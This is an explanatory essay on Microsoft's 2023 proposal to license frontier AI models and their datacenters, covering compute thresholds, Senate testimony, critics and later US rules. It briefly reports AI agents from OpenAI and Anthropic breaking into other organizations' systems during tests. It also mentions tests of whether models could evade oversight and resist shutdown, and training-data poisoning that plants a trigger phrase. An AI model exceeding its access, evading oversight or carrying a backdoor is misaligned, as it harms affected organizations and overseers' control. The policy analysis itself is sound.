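# Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license advanced AI models and the datacenters that run them

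## What Microsoft proposed in 2023, and when

On May 25, 2023, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed that governments license the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, somewhat as they license airliners and banks. Developers would need a license for the few general-purpose models at or near the frontier of the technology, and operators of the datacenters that host those models would need one too. Microsoft also proposed three duties, which it called KY3C: know your cloud (a developer must know which datacenters run its model), know your customer (the company that deals with users must know who they are) and know your content (the public must be able to tell when a machine made a video or a recording). Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, wrote the foreword and defended the plan before a US Senate subcommittee that September.

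### Models, compute and licenses

The licenses concern foundation models, a kind of AI system. For years, engineers built a separate, smaller model for each job, such as translating between two languages, and trained it on examples that people had labeled for that job. A foundation model learns from a huge, general set of data, such as billions of pages of public text, and can then do many jobs without being trained for each one. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the usual example at the time. Microsoft calls the few most advanced foundation models "highly capable" and argues for treating them differently because they are hard to predict. It wrote that as models grew, they showed some abilities that nobody had foreseen or could have observed in smaller ones, and that it sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only after a controlled release to users.

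To train a model, a computer starts with a very large set of numbers, called weights. It checks how well they predict the training data, adjusts them slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting weights are the model, so anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run it. Microsoft called the weights "crown jewels" and warned that moving them from one country to another is trivially easy.

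Deployment, which makes the finished model available for use, needs less specialized hardware than training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a single supercomputer that Microsoft had built near Des Moines, Iowa, while the deployed model runs in datacenters in several countries. A rule about deployment therefore applies to many more datacenters than the few used for training.

Compute is the amount of calculation that either activity uses. Engineers count it in operations, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. For training a language model, a common estimate is:

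operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of word fragments in the training data)

The six comes from roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, plus about four more when the computer works out how to correct that weight. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 2 trillion word fragments therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each completing 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in two weeks, and a thousand would take twenty. The total is the same in both cases, so a regulator who wants to compare models looks at total operations rather than the speed of the machine.

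Few organizations own ten thousand such chips. Many rent them from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing power from its own datacenters, as Microsoft does through Azure. The provider knows who is renting and roughly how much they use, which is a large part of why datacenters are an attractive place to enforce rules.

Microsoft's blueprint includes licenses, a public national registry of high-risk AI systems, and, as one possibility, reports to a regulator when someone uses as much compute as a large training run would take. Only the licenses let the regulator refuse permission, because a company must hold one before it acts. Registration just puts a company or product on a list, and a reporting duty requires a company to tell the regulator something but not to wait for an answer.

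KUOW, a public radio station in Seattle, reported that Smith used Boeing as an example at the September hearing. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies that a new plane is safe before Boeing can sell it to an airline, so the approval applies to a product. For datacenters, Microsoft compared licensing to that of telecommunications network operators, where the license belongs to a firm and depends on its continuing conduct. The plan thus combines two different kinds of license.

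### The technology stack and its rules

Microsoft based its proposal on the idea that the law should follow the way engineers build AI services, which is in layers that each rely on the one beneath. Engineers call these layers a technology stack. The blueprint divides the stack into five layers and, in a second chart, attaches rules to three of them.

| Layer, from the top | What it is | Proposed rule |
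|---|---|---|
| Applications | Programs that people use, such as ChatGPT, Bing Chat or GitHub Copilot | Comply with existing law, and with the law as it develops |
| API services | Connections through which applications reach a model | None of its own |
| Powerful pre-trained models | Models such as GPT-4 | Safety and security requirements before release; then a license to deploy for permitted uses, in a licensed datacenter, with monitoring afterwards |
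| Machine-learning acceleration software | Software that speeds up the building and running of large models | None of its own |
| AI datacenter infrastructure | Large clusters of specialized chips with fast connections between them | A license to train and deploy powerful models, with conditions on security, export controls and human control of AI in critical infrastructure |

A question to a chatbot passes through the stack from top to bottom. The user types the question into the application, which sends it through an API (application programming interface) to the model. The model computes a reply on chips in a datacenter, and acceleration software speeds up the computation. A business that builds its own application on GPT-4 pays for access to the API and never handles the weights or the chips.

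For AI applications, Microsoft mostly wanted governments to enforce existing laws. Its example was a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. The law forbids the bank to discriminate by race or gender, whether a loan officer or a program makes the decision. Microsoft observed that no one was proposing to let a defendant tell a court that "a machine made me do it." It thought agencies lacked expertise, and that the Food and Drug Administration, for example, would need people who could judge the use of AI in clinical trials. Applying most ordinary law to applications makes sense because the same model can help one customer write advertisements and another screen job applicants, and how it is used becomes clear only in the application.

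Microsoft proposed new law for highly capable models and the datacenters that run them, preferably under a new government agency. The blueprint's chart and text differ on what the model license permits. In the chart, a developer meets safety requirements before release and then gets a license to deploy. The text describes a license "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model. If the license comes only at deployment, the weights already exist when the regulator decides, and a thief could already have copied them. A license to develop would let the regulator stop the work earlier. The chart partly covers this gap because its datacenter license extends to training, but it leaves open whether anyone would have to approve a particular training run.

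Microsoft gave little explanation for proposing no rule at two of the layers, writing only that law can "probably" do the most good at the other three. Yet one of the two is the API layer, where Microsoft sells access to GPT-4 through its Azure OpenAI Service and adds safety systems on top of the model. The plan would still cover the service, since the duty to know the customer would fall on whichever company deals directly with that customer. By September this question had mostly gone away, because Smith (2023), in his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, reduced the stack to three layers and covered APIs under applications. He also conceded that different engineers might draw the stack differently, which is a reason to be cautious about writing its layers into a statute.

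### The five points

Licensing is only part of the blueprint, which makes five recommendations:

1. Governments and companies should build on existing safety frameworks, above all the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had finished four months earlier.
2. The law should require "safety brakes", a built-in means of detecting unintended behavior and disengaging the system, wherever AI controls critical infrastructure such as the power grid.
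3. Lawmakers should design a legal framework around the technology stack, including the new licenses for models and datacenters.
4. Companies should be more open about their AI systems, and academics and nonprofits should get better access to AI and computing power.
5. Governments and companies should form partnerships that use AI against the social problems AI will bring.

The third point contains most of the licensing plan. The second point depends on the third, because AI that runs designated critical infrastructure could operate only in a licensed datacenter. The datacenter's operator would have to be able to apply a second brake if the first one failed. The KY3C duties also belong mainly to the third point, although Microsoft returned to labeling AI-made content under the fourth.

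Microsoft called the licensing proposals "early ideas" that would need further development, and said that every part of the blueprint would benefit from wider discussion. The blueprint was not draft legislation, and it left open which models should count as highly capable and, in some situations, who should collect information about customers. It is better read as an outline of who should answer to a regulator, and for what, than as a finished scheme.

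### From Altman's testimony to Smith's

OpenAI, Microsoft's close partner, called for licenses first. On May 16, 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Asked what he would do, Altman proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license, and asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need one. Altman replied, "Yes. We've been calling for this." He also agreed that the agency should be able to revoke a license.

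Altman was more careful in writing. In answers dated June 22, Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, those likely to exceed models already shown to be safe. That wording could exempt OpenAI's existing products. He noted that licenses are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and named two unsolved problems: how to define the models and how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms.

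Microsoft published its blueprint nine days after the hearing, partly in response to a White House request for safety commitments from AI companies. It endorsed Altman's call and went further by proposing to license datacenters too. In *Governing AI*, the speech that launched the blueprint in Washington, Smith predicted that AI would come to require a license, as airplanes and automobiles do, and asked for a process quick enough not to slow innovation. Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft*, a report for *Fortune* published the same day, noted that Google had released its own policy paper that week. Google had not asked for a new agency and preferred that existing regulators update their rules. The two companies mostly agreed about applications, and Microsoft quoted Google's paper with approval, but they disagreed about whether frontier models needed their own regulator.

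On June 29, in Brussels, Smith argued in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) that licensing for highly capable models and obligations for AI infrastructure should be key elements of a voluntary G7 code, which member countries would then write into their national systems. On July 21, Microsoft put its support for the plan in writing in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), where it accepted the White House's voluntary commitments and added several of its own.

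The detailed list, Microsoft (2023), is dated July 19 and has fourteen items. In the eighth, Microsoft promises to support a licensing regime for highly capable models, and in the ninth, an expanded know-your-customer rule. Unlike a promise to test high-risk systems with independent experts before deployment, these two commit Microsoft to back a law, and they require little of the company until someone writes one.

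Smith testified on September 12 before the same subcommittee that had heard Altman. Its leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had by then released an outline for legislation, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Smith could therefore present Microsoft's plan as support for something senators had already proposed. He restated the model license, the datacenter license and KY3C, in places more tentatively than in May. He said it was "appropriate for Congress to consider" licensing, and that the effect on open-source models, whose weights anyone may download, was among the consequences that still needed deep thought.

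Microsoft still held this position on October 26, in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The company supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. Altman later moved away from the idea. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post on that session, *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

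## Which models would need a license, and what it would demand

Microsoft meant its license for the few models at the frontier, not for "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today", and it offered to share its technical knowledge to help governments set the threshold. Setting it is difficult, and most of the plan depends on it. A low threshold would require university labs and small companies to get a regulator's permission for ordinary work, while a high one could let a dangerous model reach the public without anyone checking it.

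### A threshold measured in operations

Microsoft considered two kinds of threshold for requiring a license. A compute threshold would cover any model trained with more than a set number of operations. A capability threshold would cover any model with certain abilities, either because they matter for safety and security or because they are breakthroughs that people should understand before going further. Microsoft called compute a tractable stand-in for capability, but "imperfect in several ways" and unlikely to last. It thought governments might still have to start with compute, as the best option available, and move to a capability threshold "in short order".

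The attraction of compute is that a developer can work out the number before training starts. Take a model with 400 billion weights (engineers also call them parameters) that learns from 15 trillion word fragments, or tokens. At six operations per weight per token:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with weights anyone can download, is about this size. The example model's training compute is well above one legal threshold and below another. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer takes on extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.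 The example model would need almost three times as much compute to reach the American threshold. Its developer could use that much by training on about 42 trillion tokens, or by keeping the same data and building a model with 1.1 trillion weights.

The choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ affects how many companies would need a license. GPT-4 was probably the first model over 10²⁵. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed had passed that mark. It put far fewer above 10²⁶, among them xAI's Grok 3. A 10²⁵ threshold would have covered one or two models when Microsoft published its blueprint, and dozens about two years later. A regulator who wanted to license only the most advanced models would have to keep raising the threshold.

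### Why Microsoft wanted to replace it

Microsoft itself objected to using compute to measure ability, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer operations and a new design could change the relationship between the two entirely. The simple estimate also overstates compute for models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, because it multiplies by the full number. It omits the training developers now do after the initial run, which improves a model considerably by having it practice on problems with checkable answers. It also omits the extra calculation they let a model do before it replies.

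A capability threshold would avoid these difficulties, but someone has to decide which abilities matter and how to measure them. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief, warned that there is no obvious or value-neutral way to turn a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a working rule, and that in some cases doing so is not technically feasible. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had run early tests of whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. Microsoft cited the center's conclusion that neither model was capable enough to do so.

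A result like that applies to a model in a particular setup. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* argues that frontier systems have no fixed ceiling on their abilities, because those abilities change with additional training and with the software around them. A model that looks unremarkable when tested alone could become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to an automated pipeline with access to real computers. If that is right, the regulator has to test whole systems and retest them when they change.

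Timing is a further problem. A developer can calculate compute in advance but can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists. Forecasts help a little, though Microsoft itself said that larger models had surprised it. With a pure capability threshold, a developer therefore can't reliably tell whether it needs permission to begin training, so such a threshold suits a license to release a model much better than a license to develop one. If Congress had moved from a compute threshold to a capability threshold, as Microsoft suggested, it would probably still have needed the compute threshold to decide which models required a license before training.

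The federal government eventually tried a capability threshold. An executive order of June 2026 told the National Security Agency to work with other agencies on a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to an analysis for Just Security. A developer could ask the government whether its model qualified, according to Lawfare. Secrecy makes the test harder to game, but it also prevents companies from looking up the threshold and planning around it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

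### What a licensee would have to do

Microsoft gave the license three goals. The first was to ensure that developers meet safety and security objectives while building and releasing a model. The second was to keep licensees and the regulator sharing information, so that the regulator learns promptly of anything relevant to those objectives. The third was to give countries with similar aims a basis for working together, since a domestic license does little about model weights copied to another country.

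If the threshold were low enough to cover the 3.6 × 10²⁵ run from the example, the license conditions would require the company to notify the regulator before training began. The company would also have to assess the model's risks, looking particularly for dangerous abilities and breakthroughs, and have internal and outside experts test the model extensively before release. There would be "multiple checkpoints along the way", but Microsoft did not explain what would happen at a checkpoint, or whether the regulator or the developer would decide if work could continue.

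Release would depend on how risky the model appeared and on how well users, regulators and others could manage the remaining risk. This would allow for release in stages. For example, a model that is very good at finding software flaws might go first to companies that can fix them, as when Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of partners in April 2026. After release, a company would keep monitoring its model to check that the guardrails worked and that people remained in control.

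The requirement for outside testers goes beyond Microsoft's own voluntary commitment, which called only for experts "independent of the product teams". Those experts may still be Microsoft employees.

The list doesn't set a standard that a model must meet to get a license. Nearly every item is a procedure, such as notification, assessment, testing or monitoring. If tests showed that a model gave a novice modest help toward making a pathogen, Microsoft's plan would provide no way to decide whether that was too much. It is therefore unclear when the regulator could refuse a license to a company that had followed every step. Microsoft offered to help governments define the requirements, which is reasonable for an outline, but this leaves the hardest part of a licensing law unwritten and makes the cost of compliance impossible to estimate.

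### From "develop or deploy" to "mostly" deploy

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia raised these gaps at the September 2023 hearing. He told Smith that a statute has to define what it regulates, and asked whether the license would be for training a model to a certain level, selling access to it, or buying and using it. Smith replied that the answer might vary, "but mostly I would say it should be a license to deploy", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. For training, he suggested disclosure instead, under which a developer might have to tell an independent authority when a run begins, depending on its purpose, and when it ends, so that the authority could follow the work.

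This is narrower than the license "to develop or deploy" in the blueprint's text, though it matches the blueprint's chart. Advance notice, previously one condition of a license, became the main rule for training.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the hearing a practical argument for stopping there. He said that most models' weights would fit on a large USB drive, that people could train a model in a datacenter anywhere in the world, and that they would do so abroad if American rules stopped them at home. In his view, regulators could effectively control only use and deployment.

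But some harms can occur before release. Thieves can copy a model's weights, a company can use a powerful model internally without ever selling it, and tests can go wrong. In August, Gao (2026) noted in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a Chinese-language report for the business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both confirmed that their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests. A deployment license would not by itself have governed those tests. Under Smith's disclosure rule, the authority would learn that a training run was under way, but the rule would not give it the power to halt the run.

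The proposed license narrowed in this respect but expanded to cover some applications. In May, Microsoft had mostly left applications to existing law. In September, Smith's written testimony endorsed a licensing regime for "AI models and uses", and he told the senators that certain of the highest-risk applications should need a license, as should frontier models. Dally leaned toward regulating by use. He contrasted a model that determines a medical procedure with one that controls a building's temperature, where a mistake might only waste some power. Licensing by use would cover less capable models put to dangerous uses, but it would also apply to many more companies than the few Microsoft first had in mind.

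### How far the aircraft comparison goes

Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a license for an Office product that used a GPT model, or whether the model itself would need one before its developer could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter, and pointed to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's planes. A future "GPT-12" would likewise have to be certified as safe and then licensed before its release. To keep the government from slowing everything down, he wanted shared industry standards for training, national regulation built on them, and some international coordination. He said civil aviation had worked this way since the 1940s.

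The aircraft comparison helps explain why a company that builds on a licensed model should not have to repeat the whole process, just as an airline does not recertify the wings of the planes it flies. It is less helpful in explaining what the regulator would certify. Boeing submits a design for a particular use and must get approval for major changes to it. A general-purpose model has no single use, and customers constantly change it by training it further or connecting it to new tools. The regulator could not keep up if every change needed approval, but if none did, the certificate would soon stop describing the models in use.

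In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examined the broader category of regulation that includes aircraft certification, in which a company must run certain tests and the government bases its permission on the results. They found several reasons to think that a simplistic version of this approach would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable odds on the harms, and the risks may be transmissible. AI testers also have much less to help them choose what to look for than aircraft engineers, who know what load should break a wing and have decades of accident records.

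Senator Richard Blumenthal cited the Boeing 737 MAX at the same hearing as an example of other countries looking to the United States to approve a redesign. But the FAA had certified the plane without catching the fault behind two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators prevented a third crash by using their power to ground every MAX in the world until Boeing had fixed the fault.

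A regulator can similarly order a developer to switch off a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. So the aircraft comparison works fairly well for closed models from a few large companies, provided that the license includes powers to act after release, but it mostly fails for open models.

### The small model that does four things

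Ossoff asked Smith what would happen as models spread that were not at the frontier but were still powerful enough to matter. Smith called this a conundrum. He supposed that GPT-4 could do 10,000 things well, and said such a model is expensive to create and relatively easy to regulate because there are only one, two or ten of them. But an academic might want to create an open-source model that does just four things well, which would need fewer chips and less data. Someone could use that model to create the next virus that spreads around the planet, he said.

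A model with 7 billion weights that learns from 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train, less than 1 percent of the European threshold. It would also fall just under the special threshold of 10²³ that Biden's executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which was a sensible way to watch one dangerous field more closely. Lowering the threshold further would bring in many harmless models. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* had criticized Altman's and Smith's proposals, arguing that licensing was especially insufficient if it applied only above a certain scale of capabilities.

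A capability threshold would cover the four-thing model in principle, but someone would have to test it first, and its creator might not have the money for tests or know that they were necessary. Testing every small model would recreate the burden that Microsoft wanted to avoid. Smith did not want a license so hard to get that only a few big companies could manage it, and he did not want to require one from people who did not need it.

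His partial answer was that Microsoft was building safety controls into its datacenters so that open-source models could run there without causing this kind of harm. Those controls work only if people choose to run the model in such a datacenter. Even the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example, at two bytes per weight, takes up about 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive, and the four-thing model would fit on a phone. Ossoff asked how anyone could know what people were loading onto a device that was not online. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who testified beside Smith, said there were limits to what anyone could know, and worried that trying to track the entire chain of AI would require unprecedented surveillance.

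Publishing model weights may count as speech under American law, which complicates licensing them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any regime that licenses weights. A rule requiring researchers to get permission before publishing would be more open to constitutional challenge than a rule about selling access to a hosted service.

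Gao reported that Trump administration advisers told companies in August 2026 that the government would not, for now, ask for safety tests of open-weight models under its new review framework. Gao also grouped Microsoft with Meta and Nvidia as companies that favor open weights and oppose early restrictions on the models themselves. That position differs from Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license frontier models before release, although a company could consistently want open weights for most models and licenses for a few.

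### Whether anyone could enforce it

Some critics thought the idea unworkable even for large models. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law, so the government has to find unlicensed training by watching datacenters. They argued that this becomes harder as training gets cheaper. Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, whose developers had trained it on 384 chips in two months, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. At 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that is about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the European threshold.

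They also pointed to image recognition, where the compute needed to train a program to a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If the compute needed for a language model's abilities fell at the same rate, it would drop tenfold in a little over four years. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁵ around 2031, and many more organizations could afford it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that a license only for the most powerful models might be more feasible, but concluded that it would "at most, buy a few years of time".

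The best reply accepts this calculation but holds that a few years are worth having if people use them to repair vulnerable software or prepare better defenses against a disease. Each new level of ability is also most expensive when it first appears, so a threshold that moves with the frontier would cover it while only a few companies, and no amateurs, could afford the training. Those companies cannot easily ignore a regulator because they have offices, investors and bank accounts. The essay's other main argument, that licenses would concentrate the industry, depends on licenses stopping at least some developers.

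This reply is persuasive for well-known American companies but much weaker elsewhere. It depends on nobody stealing the weights and on other governments cooperating. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are also working on frontier models, would not need an American license to train or publish one at home. The reply also doesn't address the four-thing model, which is cheap from the start. A license can probably delay the spread of the most expensive abilities, which has some value but is a more modest aim than ensuring safety, as Microsoft talks of doing.

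### Rules for models in late 2026

States have passed disclosure laws for frontier models, but no American statute requires a license for one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including compute spent on later improvements. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

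Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, a first among the states, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws overlap with several of Microsoft's proposed license conditions, especially assessing risks and giving information to regulators, and the Illinois audits resemble the outside scrutiny Microsoft wanted. But developers don't need any state's approval to train or release a model. California also still relies on compute, more than three years after Microsoft called for something better to be developed quickly.

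Federal practice looks more like licensing, although officials deny that it is. The June 2 executive order with the classified benchmark called for a voluntary framework that would let the government and selected partners use new models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios described as a green light.

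In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, technology policy analyst Adam Conner recounts these events and concludes that together they amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. Conner (2026) used the same label in October in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that frequently opposes the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also described the June order as in effect an involuntary licensing and preapproval regime. However, a White House official told CNBC, in a report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government does not give approvals for private companies' releases.

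The label fits in part, because OpenAI behaved like a company that needed permission, and what happened to Anthropic gave it a good reason to. But companies have no license to apply for and no known standard to meet, and the government acted against Anthropic's models after their release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and after the fact. The power to block a model is the part of Microsoft's plan that the state laws leave out, but Microsoft had wanted a new regulator to use that power under defined requirements.

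The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. When the group Protect Democracy sued for the documents, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page text of the framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

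Critics disagree about the remedy. Just Security's main objection is that the review is voluntary, so developers can decline to take part. Conner is more worried about unchecked presidential power, and wants Congress to consider giving the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Gao reported that Anthropic, despite its own experience in June, has asked for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block high-risk releases.

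## Licensing the datacenter, and the duty to know your cloud

Microsoft also wanted governments to license the operators of AI datacenters, to catch developers that ignored the model license. It wrote that effective enforcement would require going "one layer deeper in the tech stack", to the facilities where companies build and run highly capable models. Developers would have a matching duty to "know the cloud", which in practice meant using only licensed facilities.

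### Why the datacenter

Microsoft called AI datacenters "an effective control point" because few companies own the large clusters of chips needed for a frontier model, whereas people can write the training software on a laptop and collect the data from the internet.

Facilities this large are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Project Osmium* (2026) estimates that a Microsoft site in Cumming, Iowa, has the computing power of 156,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip researchers often use as a unit of measurement. Epoch based the estimate on satellite images, the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available at the time. A government could presumably make estimates at least as good. But satellite images don't show what the chips are computing, so a regulator would still need the operator's records to tell an unlicensed training run from ordinary work.

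The scarcity of suitable datacenters is a better argument for controlling training than for controlling deployment, because many more datacenters can handle deployment. It is therefore odd that Microsoft's wording proved weakest on training.

### What an operator would have to do

To get a license, an operator would need technical capabilities in cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and might also have to comply with export controls. Cybersecurity and physical security keep people from stealing a model's weights over a network or carrying them out on a drive.

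Microsoft did not define "safety architecture." At the September hearing, Smith used the phrase for the filters around Bing Chat, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. One program detects a dangerous question, such as how to build a bomb, and other instructions stop the chatbot from answering. If a datacenter license required such filters, operators would have to inspect what people asked their customers' models, and many customers would object. If the phrase meant only emergency brakes for critical infrastructure, most operators would have little to build.

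The license conditions changed somewhat between May and September. The May blueprint's chart lists export-control compliance as a basis for the license, but its text says only that this could "potentially" be a condition. Smith's written testimony in September leaves it off the list and treats a new generation of export controls as a separate protection. The testimony does list customer checks as a condition, whereas the blueprint made them a duty for operators that already had a license.

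A licensed operator would also have continuing duties to protect highly capable models from attack, check customers in sensitive cases, help enforce export controls, and keep a second safety brake ready for AI that runs critical infrastructure. Protecting the models would likely involve "an ongoing exchange of threat intelligence" between the operator, the developer and a regulator.

The exchange makes sense because the operator, the developer and the regulator would each know something the others don't. Suppose an intruder logs in to a datacenter with an administrator's stolen password. The operator can see the login and any unusually large transfer of data, and the developer can tell whether the files contained model weights. The regulator can warn other licensees that may face the same intruder. Microsoft did not say how quickly anyone would have to report, or what an operator could disclose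 about a customer that was also its competitor.

Microsoft suggested that datacenter operators could help enforce export controls on infrastructure and models. An operator might notice that a company barred from buying advanced chips was renting them instead, or that a customer was copying controlled weights to a datacenter abroad.

Penalizing datacenter operators would be difficult. A regulator can suspend one model's license without affecting other models, but suspending a datacenter's license would cut off every customer in the building, including those that had done nothing wrong. The threat would be least believable against the largest operators, whose customers include hospitals, banks and government agencies. A workable law would need smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary ban on new AI customers, but Microsoft's outline of the datacenter license does not mention any.

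### The developer's half

Know your cloud would make the developer, as the buyer, answer for the datacenter it chooses, whereas "know your customer," which comes from banking, makes the seller of a service investigate the buyer. According to Smith's testimony, a developer would satisfy the duty by using licensed infrastructure, and the operator would have to prove that it had protected the facility. The developer would not need to inspect the facility's security itself.

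Microsoft expected developers to have several licensed vendors to choose from. Developers could also build and run their own facilities if these met the same standards, and Microsoft said a licensed operator did not have to be a giant cloud company like itself. However, few developers could afford to build a datacenter for frontier models. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Cumming site at $7.2 billion.

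The two duties reinforce each other when a developer and an operator sign a contract. The operator checks that the developer has a license for its model, and the developer checks that the operator has one for its datacenter. An unlicensed developer would have to find an operator willing to risk its own license, and an unlicensed operator could not get business from any licensed developer. The regulator could also compare the two sets of records and ask questions if a licensed developer didn't appear among any operator's customers.

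Microsoft wrote that operators with customer checks "can help regulators get comfortable" that developers have the right licenses, but did not say that an operator must turn away a developer without one. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) were more direct in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They wrote that companies that supply computing power could help enforce AI rules by, for example, cutting off customers that lack a license or refusing to run an unlicensed model.

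This safeguard also fails when one company is both developer and datacenter operator, because the company would be checking its own licenses and no outside company could refuse it service. The arrangement is common among frontier developers. Google and Meta, for example, train models in their own datacenters. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover such companies, so that none could escape by calling its use internal or failing to name itself as a customer. Even then, no second company would be there to catch a violation, so the regulator would probably have to inspect these companies more closely itself.

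### Training, testing or deployment

Microsoft was inconsistent about which datacenters its plan would cover.

| Where the wording appears | Who has the duty | Datacenters covered | What a literal reading leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint's chart | Operator | Those for "training and deployment" | A facility used only for testing |
| Blueprint's main text | Operator | Those for "testing or deployment" | A facility used only for training |
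| Blueprint's foreword | Developer | Those where models are "developed and deployed" | Very little |
| Blueprint's main text | Developer | Those where models "are deployed" | Training, and testing before release |
| Smith's testimony | Developer | Those where models "are deployed" | Training, and testing before release |

Suppose a company trains a model in Iowa, tests it in Texas and serves customers from Virginia. Under the chart's wording, the operators in Iowa and Virginia would need licenses, but the one in Texas might not, even though it holds a full copy of the weights. The main text would cover Texas and Virginia but not Iowa, where the weights are created. Under the testimony's version of know your cloud, the developer would only have to make sure that the Virginia datacenter had a license.

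The main text might still cover the Iowa datacenter, because engineers test a model repeatedly while they train it. A regulator could argue that these tests count. The developer's lawyers could reply that "testing" refers to formal checks before release.

The blueprint's omission of training looks like a drafting slip, because the sentence that introduces the datacenter license refers to datacenters where models are "developed and deployed". The omission in Smith's testimony is harder to explain as a slip. He wanted to license providers of the cloud infrastructure on which models are "developed and run", but he limited the developer's duty to deployment. He also told the senators that day that the model license should mostly be a license to deploy. If Congress had enacted the testimony as written, an unlicensed operator that hosted a training run might have broken the law while the developer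 that hired it had not.

An intruder who copies the weights in Iowa doesn't need to break into the datacenter in Virginia. An intruder in Iowa could also tamper with the training, for example by adding data that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, and the model deployed in Virginia would have the same fault. Smith's stated reason for know your cloud was to stop attackers from corrupting how models work, which applies to training at least as much as to deployment.

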